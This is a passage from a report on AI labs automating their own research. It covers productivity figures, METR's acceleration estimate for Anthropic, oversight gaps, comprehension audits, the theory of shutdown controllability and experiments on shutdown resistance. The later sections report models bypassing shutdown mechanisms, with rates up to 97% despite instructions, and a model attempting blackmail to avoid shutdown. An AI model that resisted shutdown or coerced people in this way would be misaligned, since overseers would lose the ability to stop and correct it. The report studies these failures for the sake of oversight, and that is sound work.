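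Running time is a poor guide to how much work an agent does. It may spend an hour watching a training run, or do in an hour what would take a person a day. Use also varies widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at public prices, while the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

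Success on real tasks is more informative. OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the 4-to-8-hour group. The figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine, and these may well be the more open-ended ones.

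OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of research work. In January most of it was code. By August agents were also doing much more troubleshooting and monitoring of experiments, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the words they produced. The word count is weak evidence about who makes the decisions, since an important decision can take one sentence. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and judge the results. By its own measurements, it now has an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

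Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure covers only production code. Anthropic's leaders, who also count scripts and experimental code, have put the share at 90% or more. The 80% figure is probably an underestimate, because Anthropic cannot trace every line and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining code.

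In August Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI to measure how much of its research and development Claude does, a more direct measure of Claude's role in research than its share of the code. Bodkin and colleagues report that Claude "leads" 26% of this work, meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of it.

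Anthropic's experiments suggest that choosing what to do is still harder for AI than doing it. In one, the company had agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

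Another experiment used 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Anthropic showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, given the session's outcome, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. Choosing moments when the researcher had gone wrong favoured the models. On 127 others, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' answers were rated better only about 20% of the time.

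Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although Google's chief executive had said in the spring that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Both statements can be true, because writing code is only one part of research.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. The size of the overstatement depends on what engineers' work involves besides merging code.

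Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five of them spent on coding, and AI makes coding eight times faster. The other steps take as long as before. In the last column, AI also writes twice as much code for the same project, and people have to review all of it:

| Step | Without AI | Coding 8 times faster | Coding 8 times faster, twice as much code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 5 weeks | 0.6 weeks | 1.25 weeks |
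| Choosing ideas and interpreting results | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Waiting for computing power | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Reviewing code | 1 week | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Total | 10 weeks | 5.6 weeks | 7.25 weeks |
| Code per week, compared with before | 1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Projects per week, compared with before | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

The lab in the last column produces the most code but finishes fewer projects than the lab in the middle column. Ranking the two by lines of code alone would put them in the wrong order.

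The middle column is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *f* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If *f* is one half, even instant coding would at most double the pace. Anthropic already ran into this problem when human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew.

But this simple version cannot explain Anthropic's figure. If half the work is something other than coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of code, then a lab can at most double its output of code. Anthropic's engineers increased theirs eightfold, so they must also be using more code for each unit of other work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled what that implies. One standard assumption in economics is that people can partly replace one kind of work with another, for example by testing an idea in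 code instead of thinking about it for longer. If coding and other work matter equally, then

output = √(code × other work)

and eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output. Kwa found that every model he tried put the gain from coding agents above a factor of two. Others at METR disagree with him.

His result assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and that code is no more verbose, which is doubtful. In the discussion of Kwa's post, one reader said they could test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but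 they did not save Anthropic four years of research, because it would be very unlikely to have paid someone to spend that long on them.

More productive researchers also have to share a limited amount of computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that doubling the pace of AI progress would take researchers working about five times as fast. If progress grows as a fixed power of research labour, the power that fits this guess is

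ln 2 / ln 5 ≈ 0.43

and Kwa's factor of 2.8 becomes 2.8^0.43, or about 1.6. So eight times the code might mean 1.6 times the progress. Both steps rest on rough assumptions, but they show how a dramatic figure for code can shrink to a moderate one for progress. Even so, 1.6 times the usual pace would fit 19 months of progress into a year.

### Asking the staff

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its researchers, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

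Redwood Research thinks it was much lower. Taken literally, a factor of four means that Anthropic would do equally well if it lost all its AI tools but every technical employee worked four times as fast, not only when coding but also when thinking and in meetings. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

In its May 2026 review, METR criticised the earlier survey of 16 employees in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and each answer made up 6% of the sample. METR recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options. It also objected that Anthropic had used the survey to argue about whether AI could fully automate research, and had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up research well before that point.

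Staff estimates of how much AI helps them depend heavily on whether the lab asks about speed or value. In METR's May survey (2026), participants said that AI made them about three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The figures can differ because finishing a minor task in a third of the time does not triple the value of a day's work. A lab that asks about speed one year and value the next could therefore record a drop in AI's effect when there was none. METR has tentative reasons to doubt even the value figures.

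Controlled experiments should be more reliable, since they compare the same kind of work with and without AI, but they are becoming hard to run. METR (2026) began one with software developers in August 2025, and more and more refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who would have shown the largest effect were probably the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably measure how long some developers spent on each task. It concluded that the results were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

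### METR's assessment of Anthropic

An evaluator can look at how fast a lab's models improve rather than how much faster its people work, as METR did in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's evaluators spent about eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic provided free tokens for the analysis but did not pay METR. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

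METR compared how steeply Anthropic's capability index had risen since October 2025 with its rise between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

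The 95% interval accounts for noise in the data but not for the choice of analysis method. The range in the second row is wider, and its lower end implies almost no acceleration. METR offers two possible reasons for the figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent climb look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so comparing them hides some of Anthropic's progress.

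METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. On the main estimate, Anthropic's pace rose by 90%. If AI accounts for 80% of that rise, it added about 70 percentage points and other causes added about 20.

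The 80% figure is the weakest of these numbers. As METR (2026) pointed out in July, nobody can work out AI's share of progress without also estimating how much came from human researchers and from computing power. The index also lags behind the changes it tracks.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's progress showed no such change in 2024 but roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If each company sped up once, by about the same factor, Anthropic may have benefited from the same training method a year later.

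This explanation fits the benchmark scores about as well as METR's, and it would mean that AI accounts for much less of the acceleration. But METR also saw internal evidence that is not public, and its guess about AI's share does not rest on the slope alone. More data would help settle the question, because a change in training method should produce a new steady pace, while AI that keeps getting better at research should make the pace rise again. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

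METR found that AI currently cannot make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers told METR of "signs of life". The index covers mostly well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which it said could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny adds that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticising redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague with no such conflict had reviewed that person's work.

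### How close Anthropic came to a factor of two

A factor of two matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling test. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company's central estimate there was an acceleration of just below a factor of two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

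No measurement in this field is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. When an estimate is this uncertain and this close to a threshold, a lab that reports only which side it falls on leaves out the most important information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

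The answer also depends on the baseline a lab uses. METR's figure of 1.9 is relative to Anthropic's own earlier pace, but Anthropic's public statement was relative to how fast research would go without AI. These baselines differ because AI was already helping in the earlier period. Suppose AI made research 1.2 times as fast then, and improvements in AI have since made it another 1.7 times as fast. Research would now be going about twice as fast as it would without AI (1.2 × 1.7 ≈ 2.0), but only 1.7 times as fast as in the earlier period. A lab should commit to a baseline in writing before it measures, because otherwise it can choose whichever one keeps it below the threshold.

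### The oversight gap

The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight AI development needs and how much it gets. The need grows with the amount of work AI does, how hard its mistakes are to spot and how much harm they could cause. People's attention and automatic checks meet some of that need. The gap can widen even if people spend as much time checking as before. For example, if engineers merge eight times as much code but spend the same number of hours reading it, they spend an eighth as long on each line, on average.

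None of the companies' automation figures measure this gap, and some could improve because of it. Anthropic counts a coding session as successful if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did the job without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Claude probably did get much better, but careless supervision can also raise the rate, because a researcher who misses a mistake does not correct it, and the judge may miss it too. OpenAI's intervention rate has a similar weakness. Bodkin and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish a researcher who stepped in after understanding the code from one who only saw that it had failed.

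There are signs that people's understanding is already declining. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote in 2026, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not significantly faster.

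Staff may also learn less from one another. OpenAI reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of its main support channels, and that one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Agents fix these problems faster, but colleagues who used to hear about recurring faults may no longer do so.

Automatic review can fill part of the gap. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its website and found that it would have caught about a third of them before they reached users. The company's existing checks had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement. But Claude would still have missed the other two thirds, and a model reviewing code written by a similar model may overlook the mistakes they both tend to make.

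### What happened to code review in open-source projects

No frontier lab publishes figures on how closely its staff read AI-written code, so in October 2026 Bodkin and colleagues analysed public records of code review at 224 organisations that develop AI in the open. These organisations merged between 54,000 and 162,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) per quarter. The researchers compared the first quarter of 2024, when they could detect no AI-written requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

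By the end, the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code (183% more). Someone other than the author still reviewed about 80% of requests with no detected AI use. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted requests, but that difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers of requests. Their rate fell from about 50% to below 30%, but only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

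The larger change was a drop of about half in human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, these comments were at 36% of their 2024 level for requests with detected AI use and 46% for the others.

Reviewers seem to have done more reviewing and still fallen behind. If contributors submit nearly three times as much code and each thousand lines gets half as many comments, the total number of comments rises by about 40%. This is a rough estimate because the two figures come from slightly different sets of code.

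Fewer comments might also mean that the code has improved or that AI reviewers now catch the simple mistakes. Comments fell almost as much in requests where the researchers found no sign of AI, so AI-written code may not be the whole cause. Undetected AI use could account for some of that fall, though, since the researchers could trace AI use in only 17% of requests and treat that figure as a minimum. Frontier labs have far more AI-written code than that, but also better tools for checking it, so the same decline may not have happened there. A lab could find out by running the same analysis on its own records.

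### Comprehension audits

Comment counts measure how much reviewers write, but not what anyone understands. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through what they call comprehension audits. An independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method, and asks the people responsible to explain it. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is responsible for all of it, even if hundreds of agents did it.

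The auditors study the code, the results and the history of decisions without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles a doctoral oral exam. Contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyse it or answer questions. They must explain how the work is designed, what it does in unusual cases and why they made their main choices, and they need a good working knowledge of the results. For every important question, there must be at least one person who can answer it adequately and could already do so when the team approved the work.

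The team passes, passes on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fails. If it fails, the lab pauses that work and the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team fixes the problems. Repeated failures lead to stronger measures, such as withdrawing systems already in use. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

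One of the paper's invented cases shows why the meeting matters. A team correctly answers every question about the overall design, but a follow-up question reveals that nobody understands how a key part behaves. In another case, a team that took a shortcut to meet a deadline passes because it can explain exactly what it left out and why. The audit tests whether a team understands its decisions, not whether others would have made the same ones.

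A lab would not need to audit everything. If a share *f* of its work would fail and it audits *n* randomly chosen pieces, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the lab needs 90 audits for the same chance. Even if all 17 audits passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). Seventeen audits are enough to detect a general loss of understanding, but they would easily miss one dangerous component that nobody understands. To find such a component, auditors would have to check work that looks risky as well as work chosen at random.

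In the audits, contributors answer questions about the code, the data and the experiments, which researchers could explain before agents began to do the work. Contributors don't have to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the field as a whole knows, because nobody fully understands how large neural networks produce their behaviour.

Engineers could also memorise an AI-written summary just before the meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions make that harder, and auditors can look for records made at the time of the decision. This would be difficult to prevent entirely, but an engineer who studies the code to pass the audit will know more about it.

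The audits could also make engineers scapegoats for systems they cannot control. Bodkin and colleagues would ban retaliation and hold the whole team responsible rather than any one person. But when a failed audit can delay a major release, a manager will probably want to know who gave the wrong answer. Auditors face pressure too, especially if they depend on the lab for income or access. METR's experience with redactions and the dropped compute check shows how much control a company can keep over people it allows to work inside it.

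A deeper objection is that people may not need to understand the work if other AI systems can check it better. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be good enough to replace human understanding. This reply is convincing for now, since Anthropic's AI reviewer would have missed two thirds of the bugs in the company's own test. It will become less convincing as AI reviewers improve, and a lab may find it hard to keep requiring human understanding if its rivals have stopped.

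An engineer could explain a component accurately and still miss a backdoor that an agent had hidden in it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore see the audits as an addition to monitoring and other technical controls.

No lab has tried the idea. The proposed pilot would involve two auditors and at least 22 audits over about three months, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if one piece of work in ten would fail. It would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the lab's, not counting the time to train the auditors and arrange their access. If the pilot found no gaps, that could mean staff understood their work well or the audits were too easy. The lab could help determine which by having engineers present a few pieces of work they had no part in, without telling the auditors, and checking whether the auditors noticed.

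## What does it mean to say that people could still shut the systems down?

A lab has shutdown controllability if the responsible people could stop every running copy of a system in time, even if the system does not cooperate. With this ability, staff can still limit the damage from a mistake when they can no longer follow everything the lab's agents do.

### An agent that knows about the switch

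Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, calls an artificial agent "shutdownable" if it shuts down when people want it to. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing AI, meets this definition easily. It almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down, and it couldn't prevent them from doing so. Thornley contrasts it with an imagined agent, Robot, that has a goal, knows about the switch and can interfere with it. Robot might disable the switch, copy itself to new servers, block access to its power source, or make threats or promises. Whether Robot shuts down therefore depends partly on what Robot wants. ("Know" and "want" are shorthand here, since it is enough that the agent acts as if it did.)

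A robot can achieve most goals better if it keeps running. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot could therefore resist being shut down without fearing death.

The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to influence whether the button is pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that wanted the button pressed might misbehave in order to be shut down. Competence matters because if the agent that shuts down reliably is useless, developers may prefer a useful one that doesn't.

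Thornley proves three theorems about agents that meet certain conditions, such as thinking at least one step ahead. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers it to be pressed will try to make that happen. Agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice now to control the button later. This is awkward for a lab that wants agents to work on a research project for weeks, since that takes patience. The theorems do not show that today's models have such stable preferences, so experiments have to test whether they do.

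Thornley's definition is narrower than corrigibility, a related property in AI safety research. A corrigible agent also repairs a broken shutdown button, lets people modify it, and continues to behave in all these ways as it changes itself or creates new agents. A lab whose agents start other agents also needs this behaviour to continue through such changes.

### The off-switch game

An agent may have a reason not to disable its off switch if it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot that is considering an action. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

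Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot knows only these odds, but the human knows which case it is. Switching off is worth 0. The robot can expect:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2
- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting the human decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting, because the human blocks the action in exactly the cases where it would do harm. A robot that aims only at the human's benefit therefore gains by keeping the switch working. It would gain nothing from a switch that was triggered at random: if lightning turned the robot off 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 60% of 2, or 1.2, and the robot would do better to act at once.

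This does not contradict Thornley's first theorem, which covers cases where tampering changes only the chance that someone presses the button. In the game, waiting also improves what happens when nobody presses it, because the human allows only good actions.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The robot has no aims apart from the human's benefit. The human knows what the action is worth, never chooses wrongly and loses nothing by answering. They play only once, and the robot has no other way to learn what the human wants. If it did, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. With these numbers, the robot would also stop asking if answering left the human worse off by more than 4.

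Human error weakens the incentive as well. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

which is less than 2 once *e* exceeds 40%. If the robot were 95% sure that the action was good, acting at once would be worth 9, and it would wait only if the human erred less than 5% of the time. In this simple version, the robot defers only while it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. As models come to outperform the people who review them, this reason to defer gets weaker. An overconfident model would lose it even sooner, because only the model's own estimate counts.

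Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in a more realistic model, where people make more mistakes when less is at stake. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because too much uncertainty makes it less useful.

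### When the AI knows things that people don't

In the original game the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In one of their examples, an assistant has some code that may delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both:

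| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing the type of code. The user's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. So under the best strategy the assistant sometimes acts without the user's approval, even though the user is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

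If the human knows everything the AI knows, or the AI can pass on everything it has observed, always asking is again one of the best strategies. But partial improvements can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks if the user sees only the first digit of the version number. If the user sees the whole number, the assistant's best strategy is to run one type of code without asking. Letting the AI send a few more messages can also make it defer less. A lab therefore can't assume that better dashboards for its staff will by themselves make its agents more willing to wait.

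Garber and colleagues still assume a single round, shared goals and no penalty for getting an answer, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also analyse only what gives the highest payoff. A lab could require its agents to always ask, even though in the file example this lowers the payoff by three quarters of a point on average. That loss may be worth accepting for the sake of control if the payoffs leave out something that people care about.

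### From one agent to a company

The human in the game faces a single robot and has a switch that works unless the robot disables it. A lab may have thousands of agents on machines that different teams manage, and some copies of its models may be outside the company. For shutdown controllability, five conditions have to hold together. They are a synthesis of the ideas above and the evidence from earlier sections, and no single source sets them out in this form. The table shows what each involves in four situations:

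| Condition | One agent | A fleet of agents | A training run | Copies on others' machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab knows what is running | The agent's process, its permissions and any agents it has started | A live list that does not rely on the agents' own reports | Every job and every saved copy of the weights | Who holds the weights, which the lab may never learn after a theft |
| It has the means and authority to stop it | Someone on duty can end the process and cancel its passwords and keys | One order reaches every cluster and cloud account | Someone can halt the run even if the research team objects | Contracts and technical controls with partners, but nothing over thieves |
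| It can do so in time | Before the next action that nobody can undo | Before the remaining agents can react to the first stops | Before anyone starts to use a dangerous snapshot | Before the holder makes more copies |
| The system does not or cannot prevent it | The agent can't reach its own switch, or leaves it alone | Agents do not hide, warn or restart one another | The model can't change the job's settings or send its weights elsewhere | Neither the model nor the person running it resists |
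| The lab would accept the cost | One unfinished task | Interrupted research and customer service | Wasted computing and a delay while rivals continue | A dispute with a partner, and disruption for its users |

A lab can sometimes make up for weakness in one condition with strength in another. If it doesn't know which agents are running on a cluster, it can switch off the whole cluster, provided it accepts the much greater disruption. This would also stop a rogue deployment of the kind that METR considered plausible, but only if every copy was on that cluster. Nothing can make up for a lack of authority, though. If the engineer who notices the problem has to wait for an executive's approval, the lab may stop the agents too late even if it has a complete list of them.

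Showing that a system cannot interfere with a shutdown takes different evidence from showing that it does not. MuZero cannot interfere, and a lab can try to keep its agents equally unable to by denying them access to the systems that control them. To check, it can instruct a model to break out and see whether it succeeds. Whether a model does interfere also depends on its own tendencies, so the lab has to observe how it behaves when someone tries to stop it. It is becoming harder to defend the claim that a model cannot interfere, now that a model like Astra can break out of well-defended software. Unless containment improves as fast as the models do, labs will have to rely more and more on showing that their models do not interfere, which is harder to establish because models increasingly recognise tests.

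The off-switch game sets the value of switching off at zero, which leaves out any harm caused by stopping. Suppose hospitals depend on the system and switching it off is worth −12. Even a perfectly informed and rational human would then allow a harmful action worth −10, although the switch works and the system would obey. A lab can reduce the harm of stopping in advance, for instance by keeping an older model ready to take over essential services.

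There is little evidence on what a frontier lab would give up to shut its systems down. OpenAI halted some work on Astra in August, but total computing in the workloads it analysed barely fell, so the halt hardly shows that the company would accept the losses from stopping everything.

### How official texts describe it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to be able to shut down certain AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, as the Longterm Wiki records. The bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of such a model and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, including unmodified copies, "controlled by a developer". Before training began, the developer would have had to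 be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly", describe in detail when it would do so, and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill addressed how to stop a system, how long stopping takes and some of the consequences. It did not define "promptly" or mention systems that resist being shut down. The words "controlled by a developer" reasonably limit liability, since no company can switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. But they also exclude a copy that has escaped the developer's control, which may be the one that most urgently needs stopping. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a broader duty, which would have required operators of computer clusters to be able to shut down resources that customers were using to train an advanced model.

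The committee version of a later bill, SB 53, was weaker. According to another California Assembly analysis, it would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident, but not to have that ability.

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers must design these systems so that overseers can, where appropriate and proportionate, halt them "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe state matters for agents because one that stops halfway through changing a database could leave it unusable. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, which addresses some of the information gap that Garber and colleagues describe. But the Act classes systems as high-risk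 largely by their use, such as remote biometric identification, so a lab's internal research agents do not fall under the rule just because they are powerful. A button that stops one system also does not necessarily stop its other copies.

Google DeepMind comes closest to the condition on interference. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company had expanded its framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with operators' ability to "direct, modify or shut down their operations". The framework itself refers more broadly to models that undermine human control and does not mention shutdown. In the September 2025 version, Google DeepMind treated this risk as exploratory and set no criteria for accepting it.

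The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework sets a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, the company reviews the risk periodically and adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning, if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. It can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, which means relying on the model not to act harmfully. The company must make these judgements before external release and high-risk internal use, but not before further development, so a training run could continue without them. The framework never requires the company to show that it could stop the model.

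## Do models accept shutdown when they are tested?

Unless a lab can guarantee that its agents can't interfere with a shutdown, it needs to know how they behave when someone tries to stop them. The most extensive experiment on this comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

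### What Palisade measured

The model works through a series of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will shut down the computer it is running on. A model that accepts the shutdown makes the request anyway and leaves its task unfinished. The researchers counted a trial as resistance only if the model succeeded in bypassing the shutdown.

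*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when the instructions did not mention it. These rates are less alarming than they look because the researchers had asked the models only to finish the task.

The trials with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown are more informative. When the user's message included this instruction, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the message made clear that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message said that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction".

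Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were consistently less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which sets the rules for a whole session, than when it was in the user's message. Palisade does not know why, and OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority. The finding is awkward for a lab because the system prompt is the obvious place for a standing rule about shutdown. Among models explicitly told not to interfere with shutdown, the highest rate of interference was 97%.

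In earlier experiments, from July 2025, Palisade also warned models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again if shut down. Every model it tested resisted shutdown substantially more often after this warning. Palisade doubted how much this result meant, because the warning was unrealistic and the models had probably inferred that the situation was fictional.

Two Claude 4 models never resisted shutdown in those early experiments, whether or not they were told to allow it. But in a different test by Anthropic, a Claude 4 model was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried to blackmail him. A lab that ran only the maths test would have missed this behaviour.

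### The dispute over the cause

Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the maths experiment showed confusion more than a drive to survive. The models had two conflicting instructions, to solve the problems and to allow shutdown, and no clear statement of which took priority. The team built a similar environment and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions. They counted a model as complying only if it went straight ahead with the request that would shut it down, which was a stricter measure than Palisade's.

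| Conditions for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| Instructions do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions ask it to accept a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions put shutdown above everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The clarified instructions also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. They set the priority and explained how to comply. The team had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing because it took this to be the right way to accept a shutdown. Since the instructions made both changes at once, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

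Palisade had already tried to remove the ambiguity in the prompts, and resistance fell but did not disappear. OpenAI's codex-mini still resisted in 47% of trials when the prompt asked it to allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. The DeepMind researchers then tried Palisade's clarified prompts in their own environment and confirmed that the prompts worked less well than their own.

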